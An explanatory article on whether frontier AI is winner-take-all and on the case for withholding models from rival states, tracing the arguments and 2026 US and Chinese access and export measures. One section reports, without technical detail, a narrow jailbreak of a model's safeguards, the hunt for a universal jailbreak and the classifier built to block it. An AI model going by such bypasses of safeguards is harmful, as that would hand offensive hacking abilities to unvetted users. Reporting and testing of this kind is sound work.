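# Winner-Take-All Dynamics in Frontier AI and the Case for Withholding Models from Rival States

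## What is the argument for withholding AI models from rival states?

Proponents of withholding AI models from rival states argue that the country that leads in advanced AI will gain a lasting hold on economic and military power, so it should not let its rivals use or copy its best systems. American officials, executives and analysts make this argument most often, nearly always with China in mind. Withholding models became a practical question in June 2026, when the White House banned foreign use of the newest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026).

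### Models, weights and access

An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until it does better on huge quantities of text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training and running models both require computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

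Users can access a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The provider can monitor the traffic, refuse requests or close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own chips, alter it and remove its safeguards. The provider has no control over these copies, and nobody can recall them. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

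A model's abilities can also leak through hosted access, though more slowly. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities, even though the developer never saw the weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The political dispute is about rivals who do it without permission.

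An access restriction is a state measure that limits which people abroad, or which foreign nationals, may use or obtain a model. Export controls on chips limit a rival's compute but not its access to models. People who want to slow China down tend to favour both, and evidence that chip controls work is easily mistaken for evidence that model restrictions would.

### What "winner-take-all" means

The term "winner-take-all" comes from the economics of pay. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook, in *Winner-Take-All Society*, an encyclopedia entry that condenses their 1995 book, begin with piece-rate work, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets earns 1 percent more than a colleague who assembles 100. In a winner-take-all market, a similarly small difference in performance often brings a very large difference in reward. According to Darden School of Business's *When Winners Take All* (2014),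 rewards in such markets depend on relative rather than absolute performance, and most go to a few people at the top.

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explained winner-take-all markets by two conditions. First, buyers must regard lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent; in Frank and Cook's example, two average surgeons do not add up to one gifted surgeon. Second, some technology, such as recorded music, must let one performer serve an enormous audience at little extra cost per listener. AI models come close to meeting the second condition, since a company can serve the same weights to millions of customers, though every answer still uses compute. It is much less clear that customers regard the second-best model as a poor substitute for the best.

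In this theory, the reward need not last. A tennis champion who collects a large share of the endorsement money this year may lose it next year. People who call frontier AI winner-take-all claim that a small advantage brings most or all of the reward, and they add that the reward is permanent. They also tend to draw a different lesson than the economists do. Writing in The American Prospect before the book came out, Frank emphasized the waste these contests cause. Athletes who take steroids damage their health, and once all of them do it, none has gained an advantage. He and Cook recommend "positional arms control", meaning rules that hold every contestant back at once. The original theory therefore gives contestants at least as much reason to agree on limits as to try to win.

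When applied to states, "winner-take-all" can refer to claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the leader has a first-mover advantage, meaning any benefit from arriving first, such as a few months of extra sales. A stronger claim is that the lead lasts, meaning that the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability holds steady or grows.

Decisive strategic advantage goes far beyond either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition of it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They also point out, as discussions of the term often don't, that reaching some threshold first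 might be enough to gain such an advantage, or an actor might need to be far ahead. If AI at capability level 30 can dominate AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29, then reaching level 30 first achieves little unless the others are far behind.

The length of a lead does not determine whether it is decisive. A company can stay ahead for decades without dominating anyone, and a lead of weeks could be decisive if its holder were able and willing to use it in that time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. RAND, an American research organisation, has since used the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback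 keeps enlarging until a rival can no longer contest it.

### The five premises

Proponents rarely lay the whole argument out. To get from "AI is important" to "keep our models from China", they need something like these five premises:

1. A lead in frontier AI brings economic or military gains out of proportion to its size.
2. The lead lasts or grows, so that the leader has time to collect those gains.
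3. Access to the leader's models helps rivals catch up.
4. Restrictions deny rivals that access, and the capability that comes with it.
5. The benefit to the restricting country exceeds the cost.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all of them together about a 33 percent chance. This calculation understates the argument a little, because the premises can be partly true. For example, a restriction that delays a rival by three months may be worth having if three months matter and the restriction has few drawbacks. But a person can still find every step plausible and have poor grounds for the policy.

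The claim that leads last is also in some tension with the claim that access lets rivals catch up. Withholding models would be pointless if leads lasted no matter what rivals could see and use, or if rivals caught up no matter what the leader withheld. The argument works only if access could threaten a lead and restricting that access could preserve it.

### Earlier versions

The premise about access is at least as old as Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms and source code, they differ only in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. In slides from the same year, he guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all in the limiting case of complete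 openness. He put question marks after the first two figures.

Bostrom was worried about safety, not about any particular country. If the control mechanism for an advanced system takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a comfortable lead can take that time, but one in a close race may lose first place to a less careful developer by doing so. But Bostrom also pointed out that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, and he took neither side overall.

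In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth at least ten years of ordinary technological progress. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would at least match the 20-to-30-year gap he estimates between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He therefore thinks "a lead of a year or two or three" could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months could be enough if AI research speeds itself up fast enough.

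That calculation depends on the compression, because at the ordinary pace of military technology a two-year lead would be worth only two years of progress. Aschenbrenner's remedy differs from the restrictions of 2026. He feared that China would steal weights and algorithms from badly guarded laboratories, so he wanted to tighten their security, and the chapter barely mentions foreign customers. He adopts Bostrom's point about safety, arguing that a country two years ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without losing its lead, while a two-month lead is too short for that.

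Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case for democracies holding the lead in AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who writes on AI risk, notes that Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" controlled by one nation's military, and compares nations without one to mice at war with humans. According to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he used his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to call for a coalition of democracies that share supply chains and deny adversaries access, and this time compared the mismatch to medieval swordsmen facing Marines.

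Amodei does not consider a democratic lead safe in itself. In his January essay, he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democratic governments second. He also lists AI companies, including his own.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI systems to exist by then, meaning systems powerful enough to change the economy and society profoundly.

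In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, allies align with the United States, and Washington has leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has deployed them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI across the Global South.

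Anthropic gives several reasons why the difference matters. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. A government that controls a model with a new military ability could deploy it in weeks. Better AI would also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one field would spread to others. Finally, when two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Bostrom makes the same argument about competing developers.

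Anthropic argues that a lead can last because of an advantage in compute. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In Anthropic's view, this advantage compounds because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Chinese laboratories were still only "several months" behind in May 2026. Anthropic credits their talent but blames their access to American chips, which they smuggle in or rent in data centres abroad, and to American models, which they distil and also use as research tools. It argues that if both kinds of access were closed off, "it may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

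It proposes three policies:

- tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including remote access to data centres outside China;
- restrict access to models and punish unauthorised distillation;
- promote the export of American AI to the rest of the world.

Restricting models is thus one part of a larger programme, and probably not the most effective part. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient and notes that a laboratory short of chips cannot distil effectively either.

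The figure of 12 to 24 months is the argument's weak point. Anthropic offers no calculation that derives it from Huawei's 4 percent or any other number. It reads as a judgement by people who know the industry well, which has some value, but nobody could check it step by step. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that the two leaks explain why China is close. If Chinese laboratories are close mainly because good ideas spread and their researchers are capable, closing the leaks will achieve less than Anthropic expects.

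Anthropic is more careful than many who share its conclusion in two respects. It describes a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race that one side wins for good. It also grants that the country with the better model may lose, since China could outweigh a deficit in capability by putting near-frontier AI to use more quickly and selling it more cheaply. This is why Anthropic wants American models exported widely but kept from China. Still, a contest with no end is hard to reconcile with a lead that the leader can lock in. In the good scenario, the lead and the coalition strengthen each other, and if that continued, it would eventually look much like winning for good.

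### The objection to the race framing

Five days later, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) published *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a general attack on the idea of an AI race. Their main target was the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and compares the contest to the space race. They reply that the space race had an endpoint, planting a flag on the Moon, while in military AI each side just keeps accumulating capabilities. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to conquer or permanently disable the other country, and that officials should admit it if that is their aim.

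Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They point out that a race needs a defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal. Without one, the loser can catch up later, and losing is much less frightening. Much of the rhetoric about racing therefore depends on the strongest and least certain of the winner-take-all claims.

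The objection that the AI race has no finish line has little force against Anthropic's version of the argument, since Anthropic also says there isn't one. Arbel and Tokson's point about leaks is more serious. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned at length before answering. In Arbel and Tokson's view, competitors had learned from o1's release alone that the approach worked and was worth pursuing.

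Restricting access to a model does not stop a rival from reading about what it does. Distillation does require access, so when Arbel and Tokson cite it as evidence that AI knowledge spreads, they also give restrictionists a reason to cut access off. How much withholding can achieve depends on how far rivals catch up by using the leader's models rather than through papers, departing employees, theft and the knowledge that something is possible.

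Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that nobody can download. Anthropic would answer that a lead in AI does too, because AI depends on chips. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, and that getting one may depend on chips, data centres and electricity. But they deny that it would be large or permanent enough to excuse the country from weighing costs and benefits as it does with drugs or cars.

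Anthropic hopes a big lead will give American companies time to be careful. Arbel and Tokson are also concerned about safety, but they expect that the effort to build a lead will make companies hurry and convince China that it must hurry too. Both could be right about different stages, since a country has to gain a big lead before it can use the extra time to be careful.

Sam Roggeveen takes a middle position in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that the United States could keep superintelligence to itself any more than it kept the atomic bomb. Roggeveen answers that getting the bomb first did matter in the Second World War, but that it is much less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War. He thinks the word "race" fits only if AI proves to be a more powerful weapon than the bomb and the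 United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

### Who gains commercially

Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, and it filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June 2026, as The Decoder noted. Cheap Chinese models that come close to its own are the political danger in its bad scenario, but they also threaten its revenue. Critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, The Decoder reported when covering the January essay. Aschenbrenner also had a stake, since he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside *Situational Awareness*, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

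The incentives to oppose withholding are just as plain. A chipmaker such as Nvidia loses sales when the government bars Chinese buyers, so it and its investors do better when trade is open. Others in the industry welcome the race with China but have no particular interest in withholding anything. Arbel and Tokson quote lobbyists who invoked China to support a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have freed American companies from rules at home.

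Restrictions can also hurt the companies that critics expect to benefit from them. After the June ban, Anthropic withdrew all consumer access to the affected models and so lost customers. Jacobin reports that some commentators thought the company had got what it asked for.

### Misuse and relative advantage

Some people want to keep a model from China because they think it is too dangerous for anyone to have. That is a separate argument, although officials often make both together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists separately the worries that open models may help adversaries keep pace with the United States and that they may help all sorts of people commit fraud or mount cyberattacks. Amodei's January essay makes a similar division, with one chapter on individuals and small groups who might use AI to cause mass destruction, for instance with a biological weapon, and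 the next on states and other large actors who might use it to seize power.

The misuse argument is about what a model can do in absolute terms. If it can guide an amateur through the making of a pathogen, it is dangerous in Ohio as well as in Beijing. The relative-advantage argument is about the gap between countries. A model that could not hurt anyone directly, but made chip designers twice as productive, would be a perfectly good candidate for withholding. The two lead to different policies:

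| | Misuse | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Who should go without | Anyone who has not passed checks, at home or abroad | Rival states and their companies |
| Typical measures | Safeguards, vetting of users, no open weights | Bans by nationality or location, with exports to allies |
| If the rival already has an equally good model | The danger remains, and more holders make it worse | There is little left to withhold |
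| The rival's government | A possible partner | The opponent |

Amodei gives an example of the last row. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes a partial exception for biological weapons, because he thinks dictatorships do not want bioterrorism either. He also describes filters that Anthropic runs to block answers about biological weapons. They cost close to 5 percent of what it costs to run some of its models, and they apply to users of every nationality.

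The arguments overlap most in cybersecurity, which helps explain why people confuse them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. A criminal could use such a model to attack a hospital, and a state could use it to get into another state's power grid. *2028* appeals to both dangers, warning that Beijing would have had first use of such a system if a Chinese laboratory had built it, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from Chinese open-weight models. A ban on Chinese users, if it works, addresses the danger from Beijing but does not stop an American criminal with an account. Vetting every user would catch some of those criminals, but it would also slow the spread of AI through the American economy, one of the areas where Anthropic says the United States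 has to stay ahead.

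## What restrictions have the United States and China placed on their models?

The United States first tried to control the export of AI models with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also required American permission to send the weights of the largest closed models to certain countries. According to Caixin Global (2025), even a firm outside the United States would have needed permission to export an advanced model's weights to China if it had used Nvidia chips to develop the model. Open-weight models were exempt.

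The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. For the next year, the United States had no working controls on models themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mainly about hacking. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Section 3 requires the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. They must then design a framework that lets developers ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered" frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

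The Federation of American Scientists calls this the first federal review framework for frontier models. Participation is voluntary, at least formally, and Section 3(c) rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets that clause as ending a proposal then popular in Washington for an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. But it points out that such an agency would first need a government benchmark for dangerous capability.

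The scheme was also voluntary for a legal reason. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have made it mandatory by order without statutory authority. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department claimed that export law gave it such authority.

### The June directive and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix software flaws.

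Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

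A US official confirmed that the letter came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department did not explain its security concern in the letter, so outsiders have had to infer it from the legal grounds it cited and from what Anthropic has published. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, a large enough hole in those safeguards would give any paying customer the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners.

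Commerce also cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown criticizes the letter on several points but acknowledges that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern a factual basis.

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the finding as a narrow jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for one specific kind of request. The American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, without finding one.

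Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested whether weaker models could do what the Amazon report described. Many could find the same software vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce this, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap models.

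The company ran these tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and it reported no success rates. Still, several of the models it named belong to competitors, and anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim. If the claim is correct, cutting off access to the behaviour in the report did not keep it from China, because a Chinese model could already do it.

The tests do not resolve the government's wider concern, though, because they measured only what one method of bypassing the safeguards yielded in June. A better method might yield much more, and Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

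Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block releases, within a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to Commerce recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so in Anthropic's view the same standard would stop new releases across the industry.

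The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. That model, which had fewer safeguards, returned first, for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The heavily safeguarded Fable 5 still required a licence and stayed off the market. This sequence makes more sense as a way to keep dangerous abilities from unvetted people than as a way to keep foreigners behind, since the exemption readmitted foreign employees.

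On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and compute for joint research. None of these measures treats Chinese users differently from American ones.

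Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models; how many kinds of attack it helps with; how little effort it takes to use; and how easily other people can obtain it. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the jailbreak reported in June would score close to zero on the first criterion.

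### Is hosted access an export?

American export law mostly concerns things that leave the country, such as a machine, a blueprint or a file of source code. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 receives neither controlled technology nor source code, since only questions and answers cross the border.

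The Commerce Department used to share this view. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

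The department based the June letter on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers see problems with both. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. The provision on military intelligence applies to particular countries, yet the department used it to require a licence for every foreign person, a step for which the lawyers know of no precedent. Even the broad AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights but not hosted access.

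The government's best reply would probably be that if a model writes working attack code for a customer abroad, export law may well cover that code, whoever holds the weights. Mayer Brown describes a similar, narrow reading of the letter, in which the bureau was trying to control the offensive output of two unusual models. On a broad reading, any company that serves AI to foreigners through the cloud, or employs foreigners to maintain its systems, might need a licence. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

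At least one customer sued. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to annul the directive, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. Lifting the controls did not settle whether hosted access to a model is an export. Most foreign users reach closed frontier models through hosted access. If it is not an export, Commerce can stop weights from leaving the country, but it needs a new law or the developer's cooperation to stop foreigners from using the models.

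### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it had shown its next models to the government. At the government's request, it would release them first to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, identifies the model as GPT-5.6 and the recipients as a small set of American companies. OpenAI mentioned a request but no licence requirement, so the question of what counts as an export did not arise.

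The Foundation, a right-leaning think tank, argued in early June that the executive order's voluntary testing programme would amount to compulsory preapproval. It later saw Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Reddy also says that the government used the "voluntary" system to shape the release in both cases.

The GPT-5.6 case supports the prediction much better than the Fable 5 case does. OpenAI held back an unreleased model when officials asked it to, whereas Commerce acted against Fable 5 under export law, after the model was already on sale and before the framework that the order called for existed. But the Fable 5 case helps explain OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, so it had good reason to treat the officials' request as an instruction.

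The administration completed the framework in August. It reportedly applies only to closed models. It defines covered models broadly, as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed today's most advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, quotes this definition and calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing that is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the right, had already made much the same criticism, so it is hard to attribute to party politics.

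Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration had still not released the text, and that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, it restricts access for allies as well as rivals, even though it is not an export control.

Tech Policy Press accepts that some of the tests must be classified but proposes a public compute or capability threshold so developers can tell whether they face a review. Several bills would put parts of the system into law. One, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

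The larger debate in Washington is still about hardware. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, presents a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute, and predicts that policy will fall somewhere between the two.

The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

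### China's Announcement No. 48

Beijing started from a different position, because several leading Chinese companies publish their weights. Observers had speculated since DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025 that the government would stop this. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided. Xi Jinping had called for openness and sharing in a July speech, which some took as a final decision in favour of open weights, but Webster pointed out that Xi's next point was about risk and control. According to Webster, Chinese leaders acknowledge that development and security can conflict, but insist on having both.

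In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

The clearest account of the thresholds comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. As summarised by Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the draft sets three markers for large models:

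- training compute above 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic;
- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- capability that ranks in the top ten in the world.

A model can exceed the parameter limit while staying below the compute threshold, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they may reach the parameter limit before the compute threshold. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports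 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max already exceed the parameter limit.

Other rules in the draft depend on a system's training data or purpose. China would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive official category, and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban the export of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of AI tools that generate malicious code. It would restrict the export of tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

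The exemptions are generous. In an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Serving a restricted model to foreigners through a programming interface, an app or a website does not count as an export, and neither does putting a lightweight version on a user's own device. American lawyers, by contrast, disagree about whether hosted access is an export.

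Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud would get a licence automatically. Publishing weights also qualifies for automatic licensing, a process the spokesperson described as close to "file and export at once". The catalogue does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

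The Chinese ministries propose to let foreigners use almost anything but to control who acquires the technology. Their rules would mostly cover private transfers, such as a company selling its methods abroad or licensing closed weights to a foreign firm. The US Commerce Department's June directive had nearly the opposite scope. It stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's computers.

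Effective immediately and until the revised catalogue is in force, the announcement requires anyone who wants to export a listed technology to register first. This requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put a Chinese technology's owner under foreign control. It also applies to deals already under way. Exporters have to name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a fuller version of the spokesperson's answers, states that the purpose is to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks.

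On paper, companies only have to give notice, not get permission. But within a week Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That sounds much like permission and suggests that officials expect companies to register before they publish new weights. Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the state, is the only source, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If the report is accurate, registration was quick and did not stop either company from doing business abroad.

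Public comments closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have been published by early December, so the thresholds remain a draft and only registration is in force. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, is probably right that Beijing is still letting open models flow abroad while making clear that it could stop them. An automatic licence is little burden to a company today, but the ministries could later make it less automatic without a new law.

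The ministry says the revision is meant to prevent misuse. Its spokesperson warned that non-state or malicious actors might use AI-generated attack code against critical infrastructure, and denied that the revision targets any particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead presents the draft as a move in China's competition with the United States.

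The draft supports both accounts. The risk of misuse explains the controls on hacking tools well, but it does not explain why the same announcement covers methods of making solar cells. Terrorists have no use for these methods, but China makes solar cells better and more cheaply than anyone else. The top-ten criterion also looks like a measure of competitive position. A model would drop off the list once ten better ones existed, even though it could do as much harm as before, and the ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. The criterion could instead be aimed at misuse, since defenders have had the least time to prepare for the newest abilities, but the ministry did not give this reason, and it would not explain the controls on solar cells.

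### The grounds for each measure

The June directive is the hardest measure to classify. Concern about misuse does not explain why it let American criminals keep their accounts until Anthropic shut everything down, and competition with China does not explain why it cut off Canadians. The way officials ended it is better evidence of what they wanted. They let vetted users back in first and lifted the controls after Anthropic had repaired its safeguards. The last column of the table classifies the other measures in the same way, based more on their design than on the official explanation.

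| Measure | What it restricts | From whom | Stated ground | Misuse or relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (not enforced) | Weights of the largest closed models | Certain countries, including China | National security | Mostly relative advantage |
| US Commerce letter, 12 June 2026 (lifted 30 June) | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every foreign person; in practice, everyone | National security, including diversion to foreign military intelligence | Mostly misuse, in the legal form of a measure against rivals |
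| GPT-5.6 limited release, June 2026 | Early access to the model | Everyone outside a small group of partners | Preparation of the cyber framework | Mostly misuse |
| US Executive Order 14409 and August framework | Release of covered models during government review | Everyone except the government | Cyber capabilities | Misuse, though the effect on foreign governments is unknown |
| US National Security Agency request, December 2026 | Cryptography research | Everyone outside a small team | Weaknesses the companies had found | Misuse, as far as is publicly known |
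| China's draft thresholds for large models | Transfer of the technology, but not hosted access | Any foreign recipient, with automatic licences for open release | Security and human control of AI | Mostly relative advantage |
| China's draft controls on AI hacking tools | Generation of malicious code; discovery of vulnerabilities | Any foreign recipient | Attacks on critical systems | Mostly misuse |
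| China's draft controls on models trained on sensitive data | Transfer of such models, whatever their size | Any foreign recipient | Data security | Neither; the aim is to protect secrets |

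## Can an early lead in AI grow instead of shrinking?

Technological leads have usually shrunk. The online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, gives Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples. But measures to keep a rival behind rest on the premise that a lead in frontier AI will last or grow.

Leads shrink partly because copying is easier than inventing. A follower can see which approaches worked and skip the dead ends. It also learns techniques from papers, the leader's products and the leader's former employees. Meanwhile, each improvement takes the leader more work than the last.

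Three feedback loops could widen an early lead. AI can speed up AI research, so a country with better models may build the next ones sooner. Developers can learn where their models fail from heavy use. And a country that earns more from AI can spend more on compute, which improves its models and lets it serve more users.

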